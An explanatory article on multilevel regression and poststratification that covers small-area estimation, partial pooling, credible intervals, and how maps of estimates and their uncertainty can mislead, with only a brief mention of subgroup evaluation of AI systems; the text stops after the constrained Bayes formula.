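# Displaying uncertainty in small-area estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification, and its lessons for AI evaluation by subgroup

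## What is a small-area estimate, and how does MRP produce one?

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a statistical method for estimating opinions, votes or health outcomes in places and groups where a survey reached few people. The analyst fits a model to the whole survey, uses it to predict the answer for every type of person, and then averages those predictions, weighting each by the number of people of that type who live in the place. Gelman and Little (1997) introduced the method in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applying it to US pre-election polls and comparing their state estimates with the election results. MRP is mainly used to get estimates for small areas from a national survey and to correct samples that don't resemble the population.

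Amaliah (2022) found in *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* that MRP results are most often shown as a coloured map, which gives one estimate per area and omits its uncertainty. How much readers can trust each estimate depends on how it was produced. People who test AI systems face a similar problem, because they also run short of data when they split their results by language or user group.

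### Why the survey alone is not enough

In *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data*, Wu and Stephenson (2023) use "small area" to mean any geographic area or demographic group with few or no people in the sample. All the women over seventy in a country can be a small area if the sample includes few of them.

Even a large national survey can leave few respondents in each area. A poll of 10,000 people has an average of 200 respondents in each of the 50 US states, a calculation given in *Poststratification*, a chapter of the user's guide to the statistical software Stan. The same poll has an average of about 23 in each of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives.

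The obvious estimate is the share of those 23 people who say yes. This is the direct estimate, which uses only the group's own observations. Its 95 per cent margin of error is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share and $n$ the number of respondents. With $p$ near one half, the margin is 1 point for the whole country, 7 points for an average state and 20 points for an average district. An evenly split district can easily come out at 35 or 65 per cent. Surveying enough people to fix this is impractical, since reducing every district's margin to 5 points would take about 167,000 interviews.

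According to Warshaw and Rodden (2010), surveys were too small to estimate opinion in each congressional district. Some scholars studying whether members of Congress vote as their constituents would like therefore used a district's presidential vote as a stand-in for its opinion on every issue.

### Cells, regression, prediction, average

MRP begins with a table of the population. The analyst picks some categorical variables, and each combination of their values is a cell. The online tutorial *Introduction to MRP* uses state (50), age band (6), gender (2), ethnicity (4) and education (5), which makes 12,000 cells. Its survey has 5,000 respondents, so at least 7,000 cells have no respondents, and direct estimation cannot produce estimates for them.

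Every variable has to appear in both the survey and the population data, with matching categories. The tutorial's survey included a question about religion, but the census does not, so religion could not be used. The survey also had a "Middle Eastern" ethnicity category that the census data lacked, so the tutorial counted those respondents as "Other".

The second step is a multilevel logistic regression, fitted to all the respondents at once. In the notation of Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, lightly adapted:

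$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\Big(X_i\beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha^{k}_{m[i]}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{k}_{m} \sim \mathrm{N}(0, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if respondent $i$ says yes and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. $X_i$ contains the respondent's values on the ordinary predictors, including a constant and facts about the area such as its last election result, and $\beta$ contains their coefficients. For each of the $K$ categorical variables, indexed by $k$, the term $\alpha^{k}_{m[i]}$ is an adjustment for respondent $i$'s category $m$, such as Ohio or people in their thirties. The adjustments for variable $k$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, which the model estimates from the data.

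The model fits one adjustment, or coefficient, for each category of each variable, so it has far fewer coefficients than there are cells. In an example from the Stan guide, 4 age brackets, 2 sexes, 5 income brackets and 50 states make 2,000 cells but need only 61 coefficients. Adding five education levels would raise the number of cells to 10,000 and the number of coefficients to 66. Analysts often add some interactions, so that education can matter more in one age group than another, but the number of coefficients stays far below the number of cells.

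The analyst then puts each cell's categories into the fitted equation and gets an estimated share $\theta_j$ for cell $j$, whether or not the survey contains anyone from it. If nobody from Wyoming took part, the model still uses Wyoming's region and past vote. Such area-level predictors are important because they are the only local information in the estimate for a state with no respondents.

The last step is poststratification, an average of the cells weighted by population:

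$$\theta_S = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\,\theta_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{N_j}{N_S}$$

$S$ is the set of cells that make up the area or group of interest, $N_j$ is the number of people in cell $j$ according to the population table, and $N_S$ is the total across all cells in $S$. The weight $w_j$ is therefore cell $j$'s share of the population of $S$.

Consider an invented district with four cells:

| Cell | Share of population | Share of sample | Estimated support |
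| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Under 50, degree | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50 and over, no degree | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| 50 and over, degree | 10% | 5% | 30% |

Weighting by the population shares gives 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.10 × 30 = 49 per cent. Weighting by the sample's shares gives 53, because the survey reached twice as many younger people without degrees as it should have. The gap comes from the sample's proportions rather than its size, so a pollster who interviewed a million people in the same proportions would still get 53.

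This is why MRP is also useful for samples that are large but lopsided. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) cites a study that estimated votes in the 2012 US presidential election from a poll of 350,000 Xbox users. The tutorial demonstrates this under more controlled conditions, applying MRP to 5,000 people drawn from a survey of nearly 60,000 in a way that deliberately favoured respondents who were older, male or from Republican states. The MRP estimates were much closer to the full survey's results than the raw averages were, but they only partly corrected the skew.

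### Partial pooling

The word "multilevel" refers to the normal distribution over the adjustments, which keeps the model from fitting the data from small groups too closely. Suppose a survey contains ten Hispanic respondents and none of them agrees with some statement. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each ethnic group would set the Hispanic coefficient to minus infinity, which implies that no Hispanic person anywhere agrees. A multilevel model makes the coefficient negative but moderate, because it uses the other groups' adjustments to estimate how large such differences tend to be.

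This is partial pooling, or shrinkage. With a normal outcome in place of a yes/no one, the arithmetic has a simple form. Following Si, and treating the variances as known, the estimate for cell $j$ is approximately

$$\tilde\theta_j = \frac{1}{1+\delta_j}\,\bar y_j + \frac{\delta_j}{1+\delta_j}\,X_j\beta, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j\,\sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\bar y_j$ is the average among the cell's own $n_j$ respondents, $X_j\beta$ is what the regression predicts for a cell with those characteristics, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance between people within the cell, and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance between cells that the predictors fail to explain. As $n_j$ grows, $\delta_j$ goes to zero and the cell's own average takes over. As $n_j$ falls to zero, the estimate becomes the regression prediction.

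Some numbers help here. Say a cell's respondents show 70 per cent support, the regression predicts 50, and cells typically stray from their predictions by 10 points. The variance of a yes/no answer is about 0.25 and the variance between cells is 0.01, so $\delta_j = 25/n_j$. With 5 respondents the cell's own average gets a weight of one sixth, and the estimate is 53 per cent. With 25 respondents the weight is one half and the estimate is 60. It takes 100 respondents to reach 66. (A logistic model behaves the same way but has no such tidy formula.)

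The modeller chooses what the estimate moves towards. Without predictors, every cell moves towards the overall average, but with good predictors a rural southern district moves towards the model's prediction for rural southern districts. For ordered variables such as age, Gao and colleagues use priors that pull the oldest group towards the second-oldest instead of towards the average of all age groups. This reduced bias in their simulations.

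If a cell really is unusual and has few respondents, shrinkage pulls its estimate too close to those of its peers. Si works out this bias and the accompanying fall in variance, which usually outweighs the bias for small groups. Shrinkage also makes MRP estimates vary less from place to place than direct estimates do, which has side effects when they are mapped.

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested partial pooling on a Korean media survey of 8,675 people, divided into 14 groups by sex and age. Kim drew 200 random samples at each of five sizes, estimated things like the share of each group using YouTube, and compared the estimates with the full survey. A partial-pooling model with 100 respondents did as well as direct estimation with about 384. The model's average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 respondents to 3.0 points with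 800. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but it was still 1.7 points worse at 800. Each group was a single cell, so the estimates involved no averaging across cells and the whole gain came from pooling.

Kim also removed each group in turn from the sample and used the model to estimate it. The average error was 11.1 points with 50 respondents and 4.6 with 800. So a group with no data can still get a usable estimate, provided the rest of the sample is decent and the missing group resembles the others in ways the model can represent. In this test, the sample always still included the other sex at the same age, which must have helped.

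### From posterior draws to an interval

Most analysts fit these models by Bayesian simulation. The software produces many random draws from the posterior distribution, which describes how probable different true values are, given the model and the data. Each posterior draw is a complete set of coefficients, which determines a value for every cell.

In the tutorial, 1,000 draws for 12,000 cells make a matrix with 1,000 rows and 12,000 columns. Poststratification applies to each row separately:

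$$\theta_S^{(d)} = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\,\theta_j^{(d)}, \qquad d = 1, \dots, 1000$$

In the four-cell district, one draw might put support in the cells at 62, 37, 52 and 28 per cent, for a population-weighted average of 49.6. The next might put it at 55, 41, 47 and 33, for an average of 46.8. The mean of a thousand such averages is the MRP estimate. The range that leaves out the lowest 2.5 per cent and the highest 2.5 per cent of them is the 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the true value with probability 0.95 if the model is right.

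A district's interval should come from the draws of its overall estimate, because averaging the endpoints of the cells' intervals ignores how the cells' errors are related. If the errors in the four cells are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the averaged endpoints would be too far apart. If the cells share an uncertain coefficient, such as the adjustment for their state, their errors move together and cancel much less. Each draw already accounts for both effects. The analyst also needs the draws to compare districts, because two separate intervals don't contain enough information to find the probability that support is higher in one district than in the other. That probability is the share of draws in which support is higher in the first district.

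### What the interval includes and what it omits

The credible interval covers sampling noise and the resulting uncertainty about the coefficients. In a fully Bayesian fit, it also covers uncertainty about the standard deviations $\sigma_k$, which determine how much the model pools. The interval assumes the model is right, so it does not account for other sources of error.

Kim tested how often the 95 per cent intervals from the MRP model contained the full-survey value. They did so 85.8 per cent of the time with 50 respondents, but only 81.9 per cent with 800. Kim's explanation is that extra respondents narrow the interval but do not reduce the error from a misspecified model. A more careful analysis might do better, because this model was basic, with no interaction between sex and age, and was fitted to unweighted counts although the target was a weighted average. The failures were concentrated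 in groups where almost everyone or almost no one used the service in question. Coverage for those groups fell to 68 per cent in samples of 100.

Nonresponse is a harder problem, because nothing in the survey reveals it. Gao and colleagues state the assumption plainly: within each cell, the sample has to be representative of the population. Si gives the bias of the simple poststratified estimate when that fails:

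$$\sum_{j} \frac{N_j}{N}\,(1-\psi_j)\,(\bar Y_{jR} - \bar Y_{jM})$$

$N$ is the total population, $\psi_j$ is the proportion of cell $j$ who would answer a survey, and $\bar Y_{jR}$ and $\bar Y_{jM}$ are average support among those who would answer and those who would not. If one person in ten in a cell would answer, and support is 60 per cent among them and 50 per cent among the rest, then true support is 51 per cent, but the survey estimate will converge on 60. The formula does not include the number of respondents, so a bigger survey only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Partial pooling does not remove this bias, and it adds another bias term.

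Intervals that ignore survey bias can miss the true value almost every time. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) includes a test on 11 datasets with known turnout. A model that used only the survey, and made no allowance for its bias, gave narrow 50 and 90 per cent intervals that contained the true turnout at most 6 per cent of the time.

The population table is another source of uncertainty. The formulas treat $N_j$ as known, but the tutorial takes its counts from the American Community Survey, which is a sample with margins of error. The tutorial ignores that uncertainty for simplicity and warns that its intervals may be too narrow. Often the full table does not exist. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, explains that census offices tend to publish small-area tables for only a few variables at a time, to protect privacy, and seldom record the best predictors of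 opinion, such as party. Researchers fill in the missing combinations by assumption. Marbach writes that political scientists generally ignore the uncertainty this adds, which makes their intervals too narrow.

The four-cell district shows when this matters. Suppose the census reports only that half the population is under 50 and 30 per cent have a degree. Many tables fit those totals. With the support figures above, they all give 49 per cent, because a degree lowers support by 20 points in both age groups. But if support among older graduates were 10 per cent instead of 30, the true table would give 47 per cent, while other tables with the same totals would give anything from 43 to 49. More interviews would not narrow that range.

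Marbach proposes reporting this range, which runs from the lowest to the highest estimate that any table consistent with the published totals could produce. In four Swiss referendums, the ranges were modest compared with the differences between cantons, partly because the opinion model had no interactions between party and the census variables. When Marbach added them, the ranges widened substantially, because no census table records how party support varies with age or education within a canton.

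## Which displays do MRP researchers use, and what is each for?

According to Marbach, political scientists usually summarise an area's posterior draws by their mean and a 95 per cent credible interval. A choropleth map shows only the mean, by colouring each area according to its value. An interval plot lists the areas and shows both, with a dot for the mean and a line for the interval.

### What researchers have published

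In a 2022 systematic literature review, Amaliah counted how often each kind of display appears in articles that use MRP. Amaliah coded the 243 plots in the 71 articles that passed screening. Of these plots, 128 communicated results and 115 diagnosed the model, meaning they helped readers judge how good the estimates were.

The choropleth map was the most common way to communicate results. There were only 34 dot plots, but 26 of them showed uncertainty. Those 26 make up about a fifth of the communication plots.

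Among the diagnostic plots, 109 compared MRP with another estimate and 39 showed a performance measure. Since these counts add up to 148, at least 33 plots must have done both. Most of the performance measures concerned error in the point estimate, such as its average distance from a known result. Measures like this can improve while the intervals get worse. This happened in Kim's tests with larger samples, where a plot of average error would have shown only the improvement.

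The review was a master's research report in which only one person coded the full texts, and it covers literature only up to around 2021. Because it counts plots, an article with ten maps has ten times the influence of an article with one. The counts measure how often researchers use each display, not how well readers understand it. Amaliah also tried alternative displays on the 2016 US presidential election but did not test them on readers.

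Some researchers may leave out uncertainty because their method makes it hard to calculate. *US county-level estimation for maternal and infant health-related behavior indicators*, which applies MRP to counties in 23 states, lists assessing uncertainty among the method's main challenges because no simple formula gives the bias and variance.

Analysts who fit their models by Bayesian simulation already have the draws they need to estimate the variance, but these draws don't make the bias any easier to assess.

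### Matching the display to the reader's task

*Statistical graphics for research and presentation*, an appendix to a textbook, describes graphs as comparisons with zero, with a horizontal line, or with another graph. Readers of MRP results want to make various comparisons, and each display makes some easy and others impossible.

| Reader's task | Suitable display | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
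| Look up one place | Table or searchable page with the estimate, its interval and the national figure | Local peculiarities that the model lacks |
| See a geographic pattern | Choropleth map | The uncertainty of each estimate |
| Compare groups | Interval plot in a meaningful order | Geography, and how the groups' errors are related |
| Follow groups over time | One line per group, with a band for uncertainty | Whether the model allowed the trends to differ |
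| Judge the model | Plot against a benchmark, or a check against the survey data | Errors that the benchmark or the survey shares |

People who look up the estimate for a place usually want to compare it with another figure. mySociety's *How our local polling data is calculated*, a page on a British site with polling figures for local authorities, frames the question as whether "my local area" is different or just like the rest of the country. Suppose a town's estimate is 58 per cent, with an interval from 50 to 66, and the national figure is 54. The two estimates alone suggest that the town is unusual, but the interval includes the national figure, so the town may well not be.

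That site converts constituency results from two pollsters into figures for local authorities, using the population of each constituency. Percentages and populations are enough to calculate the new estimate, but calculating its interval requires the posterior draws.

Even a correct interval can mislead someone who looks up an unusual place. At the end of the 2024 British election campaign, the pollster More in Common warned against reading too much into projections for single constituencies. Its model did not account for purely local factors, such as a popular incumbent or a controversial council policy. The firm interviewed extra people in some constituencies where it expected such effects, but could not do so everywhere. A note beside the figure would help more than a wider interval, because the problem is serious in a few places and negligible in most.

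To compare groups, *Introduction to MRP* plots the 50 states in order of their Republican vote in 2016, each with its direct estimate and a 95 per cent interval. The outcome is support for letting employers decline to cover abortion in insurance plans, so the dots should rise from left to right. The paper then adds the MRP estimates, and finally the results from the full survey. The MRP estimates are mostly closer to the full-survey results than the direct estimates are, especially in states with few respondents.

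Listing the states alphabetically in that plot would make Ohio easier to find, but readers could no longer see the trend or notice a state that departs from it. The third set of dots also makes the plot a test of the model. Few analysts can run that test, because anyone with 60,000 respondents would use them all to make the estimates.

The tutorial's map comes last, and its colour scale runs from 10 to 90 per cent so that readers can compare it with other maps. The state estimates cover a much narrower range, so the colours look muted.

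### Space, audience and habit

The number of areas often determines which display is practical. At 4 millimetres a row, an interval plot of 50 states is 20 centimetres tall and fits on a page, but a plot of the 650 House of Commons constituencies would be 2.6 metres tall. An analyst can split a long list into small multiples, which are panels with the same axes, one for each region. *Practical Advice for Producing Better Graphs* (Kastellec, 2025) recommends small multiples, as well as readable labels and names written directly on lines instead of in a legend. A map fits any number of areas on a page, although the smallest may be too small to see.

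Researchers also draw many plots for themselves while checking whether the model is any good. They can tolerate a crowded plot because they know what went into it, but newspaper readers know less about that. The British Polling Council's *Polling Lessons from 2024* (2025) reports that speakers at a public event in May 2025 worried that journalists often treat MRP projections as certainties. Experts there called for better communication of uncertainty, especially for individual constituencies. The council, an association of polling companies, had already agreed in January 2025 to form a working party on what its members should disclose about MRP. The council's president noted that most of the enquiries she dealt with during the election concerned MRP, on which its rules said relatively little.

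In *Spotlight on MRP*, a briefing for journalists, Hanretty (2023) suggests asking about "the level of uncertainty" of MRP estimates instead of the margin of error. A single coloured map shows neither this uncertainty nor how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. Early in the 2024 campaign, estimates from four MRP models ranged from 382 to 487 seats for Labour, according to The Conversation's *This is the election of MRP polls* (2024).

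A different practice, withholding imprecise figures, comes from official statistics. *A New Way to Look at Regional Survey Data* (2023) applies it to maps of changes in vacancy rates and household sizes in US counties between 2000 and 2005. The maps omit counties with too much uncertainty, as measured by the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. About 23 per cent of the differences in vacancy rates were significant at the 10 per cent level.

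Readers can easily misunderstand the blanks on such a map. The map leaves a county blank if its p-value is high, which can happen because the survey measured the county badly or because the survey measured it well and little had changed. The map omits the second kind of county even though it is informative.

Withholding estimates is even more awkward with MRP, because areas with no respondents still get an estimate, sometimes with a fairly narrow interval. A rule that hides wide intervals may keep the estimate for a county where nobody took the survey. A rule based on the number of respondents would discard many of the estimates that MRP is meant to provide. Researchers can instead show every estimate and map its uncertainty too, as new software described in *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) does.

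### What the software draws by default

Many analysts will publish whatever their software draws unless they have a reason to change it. A recent example of such software is shinymrp, a free R package that takes users through a whole MRP analysis. *Interface for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Tran, Gabry and Si, 2025) documents version 0.10.0, which was released in December 2025 and was still current in June 2026 (Tran, Gabry and Si, 2026).

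Before fitting a model, shinymrp users can compare their sample's make-up with the population's in bar charts, and map the sample size and the raw outcome. After fitting it, they can check the model's predictions against the data, compare models, plot estimates for demographic groups and map estimates for areas. *Getting started with shinymrp*, the package's introductory guide on CRAN, follows the same order, with the checks first and the map last.

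The group plot and the map both use a 95 per cent interval by default. In the plotting code, *R/fct_plot.R*, the group plot shows the interval as error bars, with a caption that gives their level. The caption labels them confidence intervals, although they come from a Bayesian model. The map's colours depend only on the estimate, and the interval appears in a text box when the reader points at an area. This suits someone looking up one county, but it doesn't show uncertainty to someone looking for a pattern across the map, and the text box is lost when the map is reproduced as a picture in an article.

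For results over time, the package first draws all the groups in one panel as plain lines. Below that, it draws a separate panel for each group, with a shaded band for the interval. Overlapping bands would probably make the first panel unreadable, but without them, readers will compare the groups in a panel that shows no uncertainty.

Similarly, the text box on the map of raw outcomes gives each county's rate but not its sample size, which appears on a separate map. A county with a single test, which was positive, would show the same rate of 1 as a county where a thousand people were tested and all were positive.

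### An example from COVID-19

Si, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Interface*, used an earlier version of the software to track COVID-19 in Michigan. They analysed tests of 128,222 hospital patients without symptoms who were about to have surgery or another procedure. The patients came from 94 counties, though most lived in the four around the medical centre.

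One of their maps shows each county's highest weekly positivity rate before any modelling. Rates among these patients were often below 1 per cent, but some counties peaked above 80 per cent. The researchers attribute these peaks to small numbers of tests, and they include a map of sample sizes alongside the first map. Without the second map, a reader might mistake the peaks for severe local outbreaks.

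To check the model, the researchers plotted the observed weekly rates against 200 simulated datasets, with 95 per cent intervals, and found a close match. This suggests that the model captures the weekly pattern in the hospital's data. It can't show whether the patients resemble other people of the same age, sex, race and postcode, because the observed rates and the simulations both describe patients.

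They also compared three models in a table by how well each predicted observations left out of the fit. The chosen model scored best. The next was 1.5 points behind, with a standard error of 1.7, and the third was 5.1 behind, with a standard error of 3.5. Their rule of thumb is to check whether the difference, plus or minus two standard errors, includes zero. Both ranges do, so by that rule the chosen model isn't clearly better than either of the others.

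The plots of estimated infection over time show bands of one standard deviation. If the posterior distribution is roughly normal, such a band contains the true value about 68 per cent of the time and is about half as wide as a 95 per cent interval. The captions state this change, but a reader who goes straight from the model check to the results could miss it.

In the plot by race, the lines for the three groups rise and fall almost in parallel. The authors explain that their model has no term that would let the trends differ between groups. The similarity is therefore little evidence about the epidemic, and the bands don't reflect this limitation because they describe uncertainty within a model that assumes a shared trend.

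The county map covers the week of 31 January 2022, during a spike in infections. That week, 33 of the 94 counties had no tests and another 27 had only one. Of the 61 counties with tests, 51 had no positive results. The MRP map still has an estimate for every county, from 2.8 to 7.3 per cent.

The article gives the standard errors of these estimates only in the text, where they range from 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points. With a standard error of 3.5, a 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points wide, three times the gap between the highest and lowest estimates on the map. Even the smallest standard error would give an interval nearly 3 points wide, more than half of that gap.

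## Why can a map mislead when every estimate on it is sound?

The estimates on the COVID-19 map of Michigan fell within a narrow range. Infection rates may really have been that similar, but partial pooling also pulls estimates closer together, even when the true rates differ. A reader can't tell from the colours which explains the narrow range.

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out how large such effects can be even when the data and model are sound. They use "artefact" only for a false geographical pattern that appears even when the analyst has fitted the correct model. To isolate artefacts, they imagine a country where the true values have no geographical pattern, so any pattern on its map must be false.

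### Raw averages scatter too much and posterior means too little

In this country, the true values of the counties, $\theta$, follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$. Measurements within a county vary around its true value with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number of measurements, $n$, differs between counties and has nothing to do with their true values. The mapmaker highlights every county whose estimate exceeds a cut-off $c$, chosen to catch about a tenth of them. (A map in many colours works the same way for anyone scanning it for the darkest areas.)

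On a map of raw averages, counties differ both because their true values differ and because the measurements are noisy. Among counties with $n$ measurements, the raw averages have standard deviation $\sigma_\theta\sqrt{1+\delta}$, where $\delta = \sigma^2/(n\sigma_\theta^2)$ is the ratio that also sets the weights in partial pooling. When $n$ is small, $\delta$ is large, and the raw averages vary much more than the true values.

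The posterior mean divides the raw average's distance from $\mu$ by $1+\delta$. Dividing by $\sqrt{1+\delta}$ would be enough to reduce the standard deviation of the estimates to $\sigma_\theta$. Dividing by $1+\delta$ minimises the expected squared error of each estimate, but it reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma_\theta/\sqrt{1+\delta}$, which is too small.

Writing $\bar y$ for the raw average and $\tilde\theta$ for the posterior mean, the chances that a county with $n$ measurements makes the map are:

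$$\Pr(\bar y > c \mid n) = \Phi\left[\frac{\mu-c}{\sigma_\theta}(1+\delta)^{-1/2}\right], \qquad \Pr(\tilde\theta > c \mid n) = \Phi\left[\frac{\mu-c}{\sigma_\theta}(1+\delta)^{+1/2}\right]$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The exponent changes sign because noise multiplies the true spread by $\sqrt{1+\delta}$, while the spread after shrinkage is the true spread divided by that factor. For any cut-off above the mean, more measurements therefore lower a county's chance of exceeding it on the raw map and raise that chance on the posterior map.

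Gelman and Price took their numbers from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, in 277 counties of the mid-Atlantic United States. The survey covered 5,677 homes, with between 1 and 261 in most counties and none in three. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was about 1.0 within counties and 0.7 between them. Gelman and Price kept these figures and the real sample sizes but assumed that the true levels were scattered at random. To catch a tenth of the counties, the cut-off must be 1.468 between-county standard deviations above the mean for raw averages, but only 1.132 for posterior means. The formulas then give these chances:

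| Homes measured in the county | Chance of making the raw map | Chance of making the posterior map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 25 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 7% | 13% |

A county with no measurements has a posterior mean of exactly $\mu$, so a map that highlights the highest posterior means can never highlight it. Much of West Virginia had few measurements, so a map of posterior means would make the state look uniform however much its counties varied. Gelman and Price worry that a health department using such a map to decide where to warn people about radon could miss a cluster of dangerous counties because hardly anyone had measured them.

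*Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* (Richardson, Thomson and colleagues, 2004) used simulations to test how well Bayesian disease maps identify areas with raised risk. The maps gave few false alarms, even with very sparse data. But they often missed areas where the risk was less than double the norm, or where the expected number of cases was below about 50. A dark area on such a map is therefore fairly good evidence of raised risk, but a pale area with few cases is little evidence either way.

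### A cancer map with no geography in it

Gelman and Price then simulated death rates from kidney and ureter cancer in 3,082 US counties. They used the real populations but drew each county's true rate at random from a single distribution with a mean of 4.65 per 100,000. For a county with $y$ deaths among $n$ people, the posterior mean is roughly $(20+y)/(430{,}000+n)$. This is the rate the county would have with an extra 430,000 residents, 20 of whom had died of the disease.

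A county of 5,000 people with one death has a raw rate of 20 per 100,000, well above the raw map's cut-off of 11.2, but its posterior mean of 4.8 is just below the posterior map's cut-off of 5.0. A county of a million people with 52 deaths has a raw rate of 5.2, far too low for the raw map, but its posterior mean of slightly over 5.0 puts it on the posterior map. Neither cut-off matches the real top tenth of this distribution, which starts at about 6.0.

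The average county had 80,000 people, but the counties marked on the raw map averaged 16,000 and those marked on the posterior map averaged 190,000. Small counties are concentrated in the Plains and Mountain states, so the raw map falsely showed a cancer belt there and the posterior map falsely showed an unusually healthy region.

The two simulated maps resembled a pair that other researchers had published in 1989, based on real deaths from these cancers. Gelman and Price took this as a sign that many of the patterns in smoothed cancer maps are artefacts. The resemblance means the published maps were weak evidence of a geographical pattern in the real rates, though it doesn't prove there was none.

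### Significance, neighbours and predictors

Mapping statistical significance can also mislead, even though a significance test takes the sample size into account. Suppose the radon map highlights counties whose average is at least two standard errors above the overall mean. A county with two homes measured has an 8 per cent chance of being highlighted, while a county with 100 has a 39 per cent chance, because a large sample makes even a small difference significant. The map would largely show where more homes were measured. Maps that leave insignificant counties blank, like those of US vacancy rates, have the same problem.

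Another option is to rank counties by exceedance probability, the posterior probability that the true value lies above some threshold. This ranking also depends on sample size, and the threshold determines which counties it favors. If the threshold is the overall mean, heavily sampled counties rank highest, because only they can have a probability near 1 of exceeding it. If the threshold is very high, thinly sampled counties rank higher, because their data can't rule out a value above it. For the radon data, the two effects nearly cancel at a threshold 1.5 between-county standard deviations above the mean. Gelman and Price advise against using that threshold, since it has no scientific meaning and would change with the next dataset.

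They did find one quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on sample size in the normal model. It is the distance between a county's observed average and the overall mean, divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma^2/n}$. It measures how surprising the county's data are, but readers want to know how much radon there is. Among the counties it highlights, those with few measurements have lower true levels on average than those with many.

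Better models reduce the artefacts without removing them. The artefacts arise because some counties have more uncertain estimates than others, and a model that borrows information from neighbouring counties only narrows those differences. Borrowing hardly helps if neighbouring counties have little in common. If they are very alike but a large region has no measurements, the model fills that region with a smooth surface, because it has no data to distinguish one part from another.

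The predictors that MRP relies on help in a similar way. In the radon example, the standard deviation of the posterior means for counties with two measurements is only 70 per cent of the true standard deviation. If predictors such as local geology explained three quarters of the variance between counties, that figure would rise to 89 per cent. The remaining shortfall comes from differences between counties that the predictors don't explain and that two measurements per county are too few to estimate well. An MRP map can therefore look realistically varied across places where nobody answered the survey, although all that variation comes from the predictors.

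### Maps of single posterior draws

A map of one posterior draw avoids these artefacts. The chance that a county exceeds the cut-off in a draw is its posterior probability of exceeding it. Averaging over the data that the county might have produced gives

$$\int \Pr(\theta > c \mid y, n)\,p(y \mid n)\,dy = \Pr(\theta > c)$$

and $n$ has dropped out. Thinly sampled counties no longer sit near the average. They move up and down from one draw to the next, as far as the model allows.

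When several such maps are shown side by side, a county with no data appears among the top tenth on about one map in ten, while a county with many measurements and a very high average appears there on nearly all of them. Gelman and Price drew four maps for the simulated cancer data. One had no highlighted counties in Wyoming and the others had several, so the data weren't enough to tell whether Wyoming had any high rates.

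The result holds only if the model is right and sample size is unrelated to the true values. Opinion surveys often don't meet the second condition, because rural areas have few respondents and also vote differently. The model then needs a predictor that accounts for the difference, or its means and draws will be wrong in the same places.

Single draws are also poor estimates. Their squared error is on average twice that of the posterior mean, so readers shouldn't use a map of one draw to look up their own county. But people use maps both to look up places and to find patterns. Gelman and Price admit that they find it very hard not to look for patterns, even on a map meant only for looking up values.

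They thought three to seven maps were enough for the cancer example, and recommended such sets for exploring data and checking models. For presenting final results, they thought most audiences "would likely just be confused by them". They knew of no satisfactory way to make maps for general use. This was their judgement, not a finding from an experiment on readers. Other researchers have since run such experiments with multiple and animated maps.

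A 2020 blog post, *All maps of parameter estimates are (still) misleading*, says that some maps mislead more than others. It criticises a US map of COVID-19 cases that left areas with fewer than ten people per square mile unshaded. These areas looked the same as areas with low case rates, so much of the West appeared free of the disease. The post argues that colouring whole counties would have been better, even though it would have falsely suggested that rates were uniform within them.

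### Why a set of best guesses is too even

Posterior means can mislead even without a map. If all we know about a hundred towns is the national average, that average is the best guess for each town. Each guess is sensible by itself, but together they falsely imply that the towns don't differ at all.

Louis proved in 1984, for normal distributions, that a set of posterior means varies less than the true values should be expected to, and Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in 1992. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) sets out the theorem as an inequality. The reason for it is clearer from the full equation, for $m$ areas:

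$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2 \,\Big|\, y\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\big(\tilde\theta_i-\bar{\tilde\theta}\big)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i-\bar\theta \mid y)$$

The left side is the expected variance between areas under the model, given the data. The first term on the right is the variance of the posterior means, and the last is the remaining uncertainty about how far each area is from the average. Unless the data remove that uncertainty entirely, it is positive, and the posterior means vary too little. In the radon example, with two homes per county, they have about half the true variance.

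### Stretching the estimates back out

Louis also proposed a remedy, constrained Bayes estimation. It looks for the estimates with the smallest expected squared error among those whose mean and variance match what the model expects of the true values. The solution stretches the posterior means away from their average:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\,\mathrm{CB}} = \bar{\tilde\theta} + \omega\,\big(\tilde\theta_i - \bar{\tilde\theta}\big), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\text{average posterior variance}}{\text{variance of the posterior means}}}$$

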